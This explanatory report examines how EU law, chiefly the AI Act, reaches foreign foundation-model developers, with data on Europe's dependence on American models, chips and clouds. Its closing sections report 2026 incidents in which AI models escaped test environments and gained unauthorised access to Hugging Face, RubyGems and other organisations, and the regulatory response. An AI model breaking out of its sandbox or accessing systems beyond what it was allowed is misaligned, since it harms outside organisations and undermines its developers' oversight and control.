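# Regional AI Rules and Global AI Models: Dependence on Foreign APIs, the Reach of EU Law and International Coordination

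## What is a foundation model, and how does one built abroad reach European users?

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks, such as drafting letters, writing software or answering questions about a photograph. EU law calls it a general-purpose AI model. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, develop the most capable ones, known as frontier AI, and people almost everywhere use them. Most users have no copy of the model and reach it over the internet, through a service that the company providing it can change or shut down. This makes regulation difficult for any government without a frontier developer at home, because its law applies within its territory but the service comes from abroad. The European Union is the most developed case, since it has both a large market for foreign models and a comprehensive law on AI.

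### From training to a running service

A chatbot runs on a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The model's weights are the numbers that record the strength of each connection. At the start of training the weights are close to arbitrary and the output is gibberish. The developer then feeds the network examples. A language model usually has to predict the next fragment of a text, and after each wrong guess an algorithm adjusts the weights a little to make the same mistake less likely. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage of training that runs through billions or trillions of examples, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars,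 which largely explains why so few companies try.

Training a foundation model produces a set of files containing its weights. Copying these files takes little work compared with producing them, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Who holds the weights therefore matters to a regulator at least as much as where the training took place.

After that first stage, a model can be fine-tuned, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a large collection of radiological images. The developer does much of this before release, and customers can do more. Customers' fine-tuning rarely changes their legal position. Under the European Commission's reading in its *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a model developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation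 that went into the original.

Running a trained model is called inference. When a user types a question, the chips use the model's weights to compute an answer, without changing the weights. A frontier model needs data-centre hardware for this, and recent models need more computation per answer than older ones did because they work through intermediate steps before they reply. This is one reason most customers rent access instead of running a model themselves.

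European customers rent access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model running on someone else's computers. Each request contains some text, the name of a model and a few settings, and the reply contains the model's output. The customer's programmers can see the request and the reply, but not how the model produced its output. Some developers offer access only through an API and keep their models' weights private. Others publish the weights for anyone to download and run, and their models are called open-weight models.

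The distinction between a model and a system also matters for the law. A model needs other software before people can use it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Filters that block harmful requests are often part of this surrounding software, so a developer can quickly change what users experience without changing the model's weights.

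### The AI Act in brief

The AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring, and sets conditions for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications (European Commission, *AI Act*). Separate rules cover general-purpose models, with further duties for the most capable ones because they could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. The model rules have bound developers since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It can fine companies and limit their access to the market, and these powers apply wherever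 a company has its headquarters (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The high-risk rules have been delayed until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

### Six ways across the border

Most of a model developer's duties begin when it places a model on the market, that is, when it first makes the model available in the EU. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) list examples of what counts, including APIs, cloud services, downloads, web chatbots, mobile apps and copies on a customer's own servers. To analyse control, it helps to distinguish six routes.

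| Route | Who holds the weights | Where the computation runs | Who can change or stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | The developer | Data centres that the developer owns or rents | The developer |
| The developer's API | The developer | Data centres that the developer owns or rents | The developer; customers control only their own software |
| A cloud company's marketplace | The cloud company, the developer or both | Usually the cloud company's data centres, sometimes in a region the customer picks | The cloud company and the developer, in shares that vary |
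| A product with the model inside | Usually a supplier; sometimes the product's maker | Usually a remote data centre; sometimes the maker's or customer's machines | The maker, and any supplier it depends on |
| Downloaded weights | Everyone who has downloaded them | Wherever the holder has chips | Each holder, for its own copy |
| Output produced abroad | A company outside the territory | Usually outside the territory | The foreign user of the model and its suppliers |

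The app is the simplest case. Someone in Porto opens a chatbot in a browser, and one company has trained the model, built the system around it and keeps it running. With an API, a business connects its own software to the developer's model. It can usually choose among the available versions, but when the developer retires one, every business that built on it has to switch to another.

Many cloud companies, which rent out computers, also run marketplaces where customers can call models from several developers through one account. On Bedrock, the marketplace run by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, the developer delivers its model and Amazon makes a full copy. AWS says the developer cannot enter the accounts where that copy runs. For certain models, however, AWS requires customers to accept a setting that lets Amazon keep their inference data and share it with the developer.

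Microsoft's marketplace, Foundry, works differently for Claude, the model family of the American developer Anthropic. Tech Wire Asia (2026) describes two options, one hosted on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and one on Anthropic's infrastructure. Even on the Azure option, Anthropic operates the inference and is the data processor, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. So a European customer who buys the same model from two cloud companies may find that the developer operates the running copy in one case but has no access to it in the other.

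The location of the servers is a separate question. Sondre (2026), a user of Microsoft's help forum, wrote in April 2026 that Claude runs on Amazon's and Google's own infrastructure in EU regions. InfoQ (2026), citing Microsoft's documentation, reported that Claude had no European data zone in Microsoft's Foundry as of July. The same article quotes a practitioner on Reddit who says a client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry for this reason. This is a single anonymous post, but the concern is easy to understand. Hosting the model in a Frankfurt data centre would address only part of it, because a European company still would not control the model.

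People may also use a model through a product that doesn't name it, such as accounting software. The product's maker may buy access through a marketplace, which puts two or three companies between the user and the weights. Sometimes the model's developer installs a copy on the customer's own servers. The model then runs on site, but the contract still determines what the customer may do with the copy and whether it receives the next version.

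By contrast, a company in Turin that downloads a model's weights can run the model without a connection to the developer, who can neither update that copy nor switch it off. The company needs the chips and staff to do so, which are a serious expense for the largest models.

A model's output can reach the EU while the model stays abroad. Suppose a consultancy in New York uses an AI system to rank job applicants and emails the ranking to an employer in Milan, so that nobody in Italy uses the system itself. The Act covers this case because Article 2 extends to foreign providers and users of AI systems whose output is used in the EU. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the article as amended in July 2026. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the rule as covering models too, but the provision mentions only systems.

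### A hospital in Lyon

The routes can combine. For example, a hospital in Lyon might buy a tool that summarises patients' records before a consultation. The Swedish start-up that makes the tool has no model of its own, so its software calls an American developer's model, which runs on an American cloud company's computers.

A doctor opens a patient's record and presses a button to summarise it. The start-up's software selects the relevant notes, adds an instruction, such as to list current medication first, and sends both through the API. Chips in one of the cloud company's data centres, which could be in Ireland or Virginia depending on the contract, run the model and return a summary. The start-up's software checks the format and shows the summary to the doctor. The whole process takes a few seconds. The hospital has a contract with the start-up but may have no direct dealings with either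 American company.

The AI Act names three of the four parties. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, for money or free of charge. The American developer is the provider of the model. The start-up is a downstream provider because it builds an AI system on a model, and it is also the provider of that system, which it sells under its own name. The hospital is the deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. A patient who pastes the same record into a chatbot at home is not a deployer because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

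When a developer uploads a model to a repository that another company hosts, the European Commission treats the developer as the provider. By analogy, hosting alone should not make the cloud company a provider, even though it could stop every summary in Lyon by suspending one account.

These roles can change with small changes to the example. If the start-up were in Zurich, outside the EU, the American developer might never have supplied anyone inside it. The European Commission would still regard the model as placed on the EU market once the tool went on sale there. The developer would remain the model's provider unless it had clearly ruled out use in the EU, in which case the start-up would become the provider. If the Swedish start-up instead downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on its own machines in Gothenburg, it would no longer need the API or the American cloud company, but it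 would have to obtain the chips itself.

In the original version, though, each party has limited control. The hospital can complain or cancel. The start-up can rewrite its instructions, add checks or switch to another model, which means testing the tool again. The developer can adjust or retire the model without asking anyone in Lyon. If a new version began omitting allergies from the summaries, the hospital would depend on the start-up or an attentive doctor to notice.

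Knowledge is just as scattered. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that model providers generally have more technical expertise and resources, while system providers and deployers understand the setting in which people use the system. A company that builds on a model therefore depends on the provider's assurances about how the model behaves, and the provider cannot foresee every risk that arises once its model is inside someone else's product. The start-up in Lyon has to work with only part of what the doctors know about which omission would harm a patient and part of what the developer knows about how it trained the model.

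Supervision is divided in the same way. According to the European Commission, the AI Office supervises the American developer's model, while national authorities enforce the Act's transparency rules and prohibitions for a tool that a different company has built on it. They start from opposite ends of a chain that runs through two American companies. Which parts of that chain can a regional authority see or change, and which could it replace?

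## How much do Europe and other regions depend on foreign models?

Europeans use AI about as much as Americans do, but most of the models they use, and much of the computing power behind them, come from American companies. Some of this reliance would be easy to end, since an office worker can try another chatbot in a minute. Switching would take longer and cost more for a company that has built its software around one cloud's special features, and nobody can quickly replace the chips that the models run on.

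A model can also be developed, hosted and used in three different places, so any one statistic covers only part of the dependence. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain but finds only one on Swiss territory. Vietnam shows the opposite pattern, with its companies holding one position while the country hosts four, including the assembly and testing of chips. A government's options depend on both the companies based in its country and the activities located there, but neither is enough to give it control.

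### Models and chips

The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual survey, counts 50 notable models released in the United States in 2025, 30 in China and two in Europe. One of the European models was French and the other British, so the EU released one.

The count comes from a selective list that the research group Epoch AI curates by hand, using criteria such as state-of-the-art results, historical significance or many citations. A model is assigned to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution based there, so a model from an international team can count twice. A model with a few thousand users also counts as much as ChatGPT's latest model. These choices about what to count could affect a comparison of the United States with China, but their effect is far too small to explain the gap between 50 and two. Similarly, only one of the top 64 language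 models is European, according to *Where is Europe's AI boom?* (2026), a column in The Straits Times.

EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026), which compiles published figures, is the most recent comparison for chips. The table shows the tracker's figures for shares of the world's AI computing power next to Stanford HAI's model counts.

| Region | Share of the world's AI chip computing power, 2026 | Notable models released, 2025 |
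|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 50 |
| China | 9.9% | 30 |
| EU | 5.1% | 1 |
| Japan | 1.6% | None listed |
| United Kingdom | 1.2% | 1 |
| South Korea | 0.4% | 5 |

The United States has 19 times as much AI computing power per head as the EU. The gap in total data centre capacity is much smaller, with 39 gigawatts in the United States and 12 in the EU. Europe's shortage is therefore mainly of AI chips.

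Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports nearly the same shares based on customs records and domestic production figures, with 72% of AI computing power since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10% in China. The two sources may not be independent, because the tracker could be drawing on Epoch's data. China's share is the least certain. Epoch's median estimate is that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100s, or about a third of the computing power in China.

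Concentration on this scale may be recent. In December 2020, the United States had about 41% of the world's AI-related computing capacity, China 36% and the EU 11%, according to an older series included in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026). The two sources measure capacity differently, so the EU's share may not have halved.

Customs records also show where a chip went, which can differ from its owner's home country. Epoch AI estimates in a separate dataset that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The similarity to the 72% above is a coincidence. A chip that Microsoft owns in Dublin counts as European by location and American by ownership. Some of the EU's 5.1% is very likely American-owned, since American cloud companies invest about €10 billion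 a quarter in Europe, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025).

A chip's location and owner don't show who uses it. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers run their models on chips that belong to someone else, and Epoch AI also thinks that most AI computing power probably goes to work other than theirs. A data centre in Virginia can answer requests from Lyon. Europeans can therefore use AI despite the EU's small share of chips, but many of their requests have to go to machines abroad or to American-owned machines nearby.

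### Cloud services and everyday use

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 70% of the European cloud market. European companies hold 15%, down from 29% in 2017. Synergy Research Group finds that European companies more than tripled their revenue between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. The largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, hold 2% each. These figures cover rented computing power, platforms for building software and privately hosted clouds, but exclude subscriptions to finished products such as chatbots. They include the United Kingdom, one of the two largest national markets.

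Europe is fairly typical in this respect. The same three American companies took 67% of cloud spending worldwide in the second quarter of 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*). Cloud companies and model developers are also becoming harder to tell apart. Anthropic entered the world's top ten cloud infrastructure companies in the third quarter (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*).

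Europeans use these companies' products heavily. In the EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute tracker, individuals' use of generative AI in the EU is at 109% of the American level, by a Microsoft estimate, and adoption by businesses is at 101%, although the underlying sources use different definitions. These figures measure how many people and companies use AI, not whose models they use.

The best evidence on how much Europe depends on foreign models concerns chatbots. *How the EU became a digital colony* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that more than 80% of European chatbot users relied on ChatGPT in January 2026. In September 2025, analysts put the market share of Mistral, the French company that comes closest to being a European frontier developer, at around 2%. These figures exclude models built into other products, such as tools that summarise records.

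The evidence on businesses is thinner. Anthropic reportedly has over 300,000 business customers worldwide, and it says its revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa grew more than ninefold in a year, as Birchall (2026) reports in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*. Without a starting figure, that growth doesn't show how many European companies rely on Claude. Birchall also cites an estimate from EU institutions that the EU depends on foreign countries for over 80% of its digital products and infrastructure, but this estimate is too broad to isolate AI models.

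There are few statistics on how much public bodies depend on foreign technology, but some cases are telling. Schaefer writes that EU institutions rely almost exclusively on Microsoft Teams for meetings and messages, and that an outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025 took some of the Commission's systems offline. The outage is more worrying because a technical fault at a single foreign supplier interrupted the work of the body that regulates it.

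### Heavy use and costly dependence

A high market share doesn't always mean that customers can't switch. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes could use Mistral's chatbot tomorrow. According to Schaefer, Teams has scores of European alternatives. The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group, argues that Europe already has competitive products in cloud computing, messaging and AI, and that the main difficulty is getting people to adopt them. To the extent that this is right, customers could greatly reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers by buying differently. Some members of the European Parliament want public bodies to buy more European cloud services for this reason, according to Euronews' *Can Europe’s tech firms replace the US giants?* (2026).

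Dependence on a provider is a bigger problem when leaving means rebuilding something or giving something up. Cloud companies can make leaving harder with technical features that work only on their own platforms. In December 2026 the European Commission ordered Amazon and Microsoft to bring their cloud services into line with the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest digital platforms, because it considers that such features lock customers in (Woollacott, *AWS and Microsoft ordered to bring cloud services in line with DMA*, 2026). The order could make leaving easier, but it doesn't create alternative providers.

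Changing models has drawbacks too. Two models rarely respond to the same instructions in the same way, so the start-up behind the Lyon tool would have to adapt and retest it. The company might also end up with a weaker model, though how much that matters depends on the task. Nicole Lemke of the think tank Interface told Schaefer that European models don't need to reach the global frontier to win users, as long as they are strong and meet European data protection standards. That seems plausible for summarising a meeting, but much less so for finding flaws in a bank's software.

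Switching to a European provider may also be feasible for one customer but impossible for all of them at once. A single hospital could move its data to a French or German cloud company next year. If most European customers tried to do the same, they would have to rely on providers that now serve 15% of demand, in a region with about a twentieth of the world's AI chips.

### Lovable and the limits of building applications

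The Swedish start-up Lovable shows that a company can become more dependent on foreign models as it succeeds commercially. Its product lets people build a website or an app by describing what they want in a chat. In *Europe's AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access*, Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) report that the company, founded in Stockholm in 2023, has raised $540 million and reached a valuation of $6.6 billion. Lovable has no frontier model of its own, and its software sends customers' requests to models from Anthropic and Google.

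In June 2026 Lovable announced an expanded partnership with Google's cloud business that should increase its use of that cloud fivefold. The deal also gives it wider access to Google's Gemini models and to Claude. Google's investment fund CapitalG had led Lovable's latest funding round. Lovable is a European AI company in most European statistics, even though Google supplies it with models and computing power, distributes its product and owns part of it.

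Kaltheuner and Saari, who both work with the AI Now Institute, an American research group, use the case to criticise a popular idea in European industrial policy. The idea is that Europe should leave expensive models to others and make its money from applications, as Booking.com and Spotify did on the internet. They accept that building on the best available models is sensible for a founder, but they object that a region full of such companies would still lack independence.

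AI start-ups often buy their most important input from a company that may want their customers. Model developers want to earn more than API fees, so they build applications too. In April 2026, images on X appeared to show an app builder inside Anthropic's chatbot, which would compete directly with Lovable. Screenshots are weak evidence, but within weeks Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, which competes with legal start-ups built on Claude. Older software companies such as Salesforce and Adobe faced less of this risk because they bought interchangeable inputs from suppliers with no interest in their markets.

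The supplier also controls the model's price and behaviour. Anthropic's switch from flat-rate to usage-based pricing upset the finances of companies that built on its models. Unannounced changes in a model's behaviour can disrupt these companies' products. Kaltheuner and Saari think API prices are low now because model developers are competing for market share, which would leave many companies that rely on the APIs exposed once prices rise.

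Finally, much of the money goes to suppliers. Every request that Lovable handles brings in revenue for a model developer and usually for a cloud company. A Commission report counts more than 4,100 AI start-ups headquartered in the EU, together worth €161 billion, but it doesn't trace where their spending goes. Kaltheuner and Saari write that model and cloud costs take up a substantial share of such companies' revenue, but they give no figure, so this is the hardest part of their case to assess. Europe would keep most of the gain if the share were 15%, but rather little if it were 70%.

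### How well does the argument hold up?

Many start-ups design their products to work with several models so that they can switch suppliers, and some, such as the German company Langdock, sell software that connects applications to a range of APIs. Kaltheuner and Saari argue that a company that wants to be able to switch still depends on a handful of developers and must forgo adjustments that get the most out of one model.

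Both points are fair, but they understate what switching achieves. A price rise at Anthropic hurts a company much less if a Google model can do the same job by the end of the week. Switching protects against one supplier's decisions but offers little protection against a decision by the government that has jurisdiction over most of the suppliers. In June 2026, for example, the US government cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. A company that ran an open-weight model would no longer depend on an API, though it would still rely on somebody to release the next model.

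Others hope that proprietary data will protect European companies. A manufacturer with thirty years of records from its own machines has data that no American developer can copy, and a tool built on those records may be hard to displace. Kaltheuner and Saari reply that general-purpose builders like Lovable have no such data and must compete on speed, design and customer loyalty. That looks right for Lovable. A good part of European industry still has some protection, but only where the company controls data that matter. The Lyon start-up doesn't, because the hospital controls the patients' records. Working in a specialised field may not be enough protection either, since Anthropic has entered legal software.

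The strongest reason to keep buying American models is that they are good and, for now, cheap. A start-up that rents a model avoids the huge cost of developing one. If API prices are below cost, American investors are subsidising European users. In a survey by CUDO Compute, a cloud platform with a commercial interest in the subject, 43% of organisations said that cost and performance outweighed sovereignty when they decided where to run AI, according to Birchall.

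Zach Meyers, research director at the Centre on Regulation in Europe, takes this reasoning furthest. He told Tech Policy Press that cutting Europe off from American clouds entirely could harm its competitiveness more than it helped its sovereignty. In Schaefer's article, he argues that Europe should instead make itself indispensable to American technology. It already is in one respect, because the American lead in AI depends on chips that can't be made without advanced lithography machines, on which the Dutch company ASML has a monopoly. That lead also depends on Taiwan, where a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost all leading AI chips.

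European governments could use ASML's position as a threat in a crisis, though acting on it would hurt them considerably too, and it doesn't help Lovable bargain when an API price goes up. Meyers makes a good case that Europe gains from using American AI, and Kaltheuner and Saari make a good case that these gains don't give Europe control. Both claims can be true, and a government has to decide how much of the gains it would give up for more control.

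### Regions with less to bargain with

The United Kingdom has more AI computing power per person than the EU and is about as poorly represented among notable models. Its main disadvantage is its smaller market, since it has roughly a sixth of the EU's population. British organisations seem more worried than most about geopolitical instability. In the survey that Birchall cites, 46% said it was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market, compared with 36% of all respondents.

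South Korea has fewer AI chips than either but released five notable models in 2025, more than all of Europe. LG's research arm released four of them. A country can evidently support a serious developer without a large share of the world's chips. However, a notable model is not necessarily a frontier one, and South Korea is a much smaller market than the EU.

In Africa, a lack of internet connections and computers limits both the use of foreign models and the development of local ones, so low use of foreign models does not show that the region is independent of them. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide. The foreign models that do reach Africa were often trained on data with little African content, and Okolo and Raji argue that these models become the standard regardless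 of local needs.

By July 2025, 13 African countries had AI strategies or draft policies, and the African Union had adopted a non-binding continental strategy. Even a binding law would influence a foreign developer less than an EU law does, because the developer would lose little by leaving a market with few paying customers but a great deal by leaving the EU. That potential loss gives European regulators leverage that Europe's share of models and chips would not.

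## How far does EU law reach a developer based abroad?

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. In principle, this covers every frontier developer with European customers. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that a developer is still testing or uses only in its own laboratory. The EU has few ways to collect a fine from a company with no staff, property or customers in Europe.

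### How a foreign company comes under the Act

Article 2 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, treats models and systems differently. In the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2 Scope*, the only rule for models is that the Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the provider is established outside the EU. A developer in San Francisco therefore becomes subject to the model rules when it first opens its API to customers in Dublin.

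The same rule applies to AI systems, but the Act can also cover a system solely because its output is used in the EU, as when the New York consultancy ranked applicants for an employer in Milan.

The two rules give different results when a developer stays out of Europe. Suppose a developer in Seoul offers its model only in South Korea. Another Korean firm builds a chatbot on it, and an advertising agency uses the chatbot to write a brochure for a shop in Ghent. The developer has not placed a model on the EU market, so it has none of the Act's duties for models. The agency and the chatbot's maker may still come under the Act, because the shop uses the output in Belgium. Even then, they would have only the duties for that type of system, such as the maker's duty to mark generated text.

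Lawmakers included the output rule partly to stop companies from sending European data abroad for processing and bringing back only the results, but its wording covers much more. *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, gives the example of a single piece of content generated in the US, India or China that then circulates on social media in the EU. Recital 22, in the Act's preamble, limits the rule to output intended for use in the EU, but the article itself has no such limit. The Commission's guidelines on transparency similarly exclude "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised" use. Slaughter and May points out that nobody knows yet how a provider would prove that a use was unauthorised, since other Commission guidance suggests that terms of use may not be enough.

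This uncertainty is a bigger problem for small foreign companies than for frontier developers, because a developer that sells its models in the EU comes under the Act anyway.

### What model providers have to do

Article 53 gives providers of general-purpose models four main duties, with exemptions for some open-source models. A provider must document how it trained and tested the model, and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. It must tell companies that build on the model enough about the model's abilities and limits for them to meet their own duties. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

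The copyright duty reaches furthest abroad. Copyright law is normally territorial, so American law governs the copying of a book in Virginia to train a model. But under Recital 106, a provider that sells in the EU should comply with this duty wherever it trained its model, so that nobody gains an advantage by training where the rules are looser.

Article 51 creates a stricter tier for models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are elementary calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb for language models multiplies the number of weights by the number of text fragments in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion fragments, this gives

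6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24

operations, which is just under the threshold. A model with twice as many weights would be well over it. At a realistic speed of 4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100s would reach the threshold in about a month.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can then argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also move a smaller model into the tier on other grounds, such as its number of business users in the EU.

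The Commission may need that option, because computation is a rough guide to danger. A developer can give a small "student" model many of the abilities of a large "teacher" by training it on the teacher's output. According to Slaughter and May, the Commission's guidelines don't count the computation used to train the teacher towards the student's total. A model built only to find security flaws in software would fall outside the tier, however capable it was, because the tier is for general-purpose models.

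Under Article 55, providers in the stricter tier must also test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks it creates. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before it places a model on the EU market. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Slaughter and May's lawyers note that the job involves more than collecting mail. But only the provider can be fined under the Act for breaches of the model rules, and the representative doesn't have to cover those fines.

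### The Code of Practice

The Act states most of these duties in general terms. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, details how a provider can meet them. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all model providers, while the third, on safety and security, is only for the few with systemic-risk models.

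Signing the code is voluntary. In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all of it. They include the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, ServiceNow and WRITER. The best-known European signatories are Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. The others are Cohere, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Almawave, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. The American developer xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta had already said it would not sign when Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first signatures. No major Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, is on the list.

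Meta still has the same legal duties as the signatories and must show in some other way that it meets them. The benefit of signing is less clear. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more trust, but under the code's own terms, following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Slaughter and May's lawyers add that the code appears to demand more than the Act in some areas.

The safety chapter matters most for foreign frontier developers because it contains specific commitments about their conduct before a release. Signatories promise to assess systemic risks while still developing a model, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

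### What the Commission can demand

Until August 2026 the Commission depended on developers' goodwill because lawmakers had delayed the application of Article 101, the provision on fines, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The Commission sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to grant it, The Next Web reports.

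The Commission can now start by demanding documents. According to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, Article 91 covers the records a provider must keep and any additional information needed to assess compliance. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it may appoint outside specialists and request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means.

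Finally, the Commission can ask a provider to bring a model into compliance, or to restrict, withdraw or recall it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*. The Act calls these requests, but a provider that refuses one risks a fine. So does a provider that withholds documents, gives misleading answers or blocks an evaluation.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

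All of these powers depend on the provider's cooperation or its fear of a fine. The Commission can't switch off a model that runs in Virginia, and Articles 91 to 93 don't allow its officials to enter a building. A developer also doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model in the EU.

The AI Office has stronger powers over some AI systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, allows officials to inspect business premises, copy records and question staff. They can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover until it cooperates. The premises must be in the EU, so an inspector could visit OpenAI's office in Dublin but not its laboratory in San Francisco.

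The AI Office also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### The incidents of summer 2026

The first serious test of these powers came within weeks. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment during security testing and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems. In September, Google reported a similar incident with a Gemini model (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

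The Commission began by sending requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia in late August, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. A Commission spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, and AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. The safety questions covered protection against security threats, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. One asked whether companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

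On 14 October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. On the same day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in Dublin that the AI Office had started to enforce the rules, but she did not name the companies.

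The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation or found that either company broke the Act.

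There is also a narrower case against OpenAI. In May, its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software repository. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit the report that the Act required about this incident. A missing report is much easier to prove than a poor risk assessment, but OpenAI could still argue that the Act didn't apply to the test.

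### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system is on the market or in service. The definition of a general-purpose model similarly excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before their release, in the wording reproduced by SpringLex's *Article 2 Scope*. The break-ins at Hugging Face and the other organisations happened during tests of this kind.

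Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act doesn't apply when an agent escapes during a test. He told Euronews that lawmakers had never envisaged such escapes, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He also called it "a bit of a stretch" to claim that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes.

The structure of the Act supports him. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around concepts such as placing on the market. A company places a product on the market by deciding to supply it to someone, and nobody made that decision here. The exclusion does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", but this is little help to the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside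 the laboratory to gather data, and an escape does not fit that definition well.

The Commission reads the exemption more narrowly. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny adds that the Commission compares the event to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why a regulator would want to act, but not which provision would allow it to.

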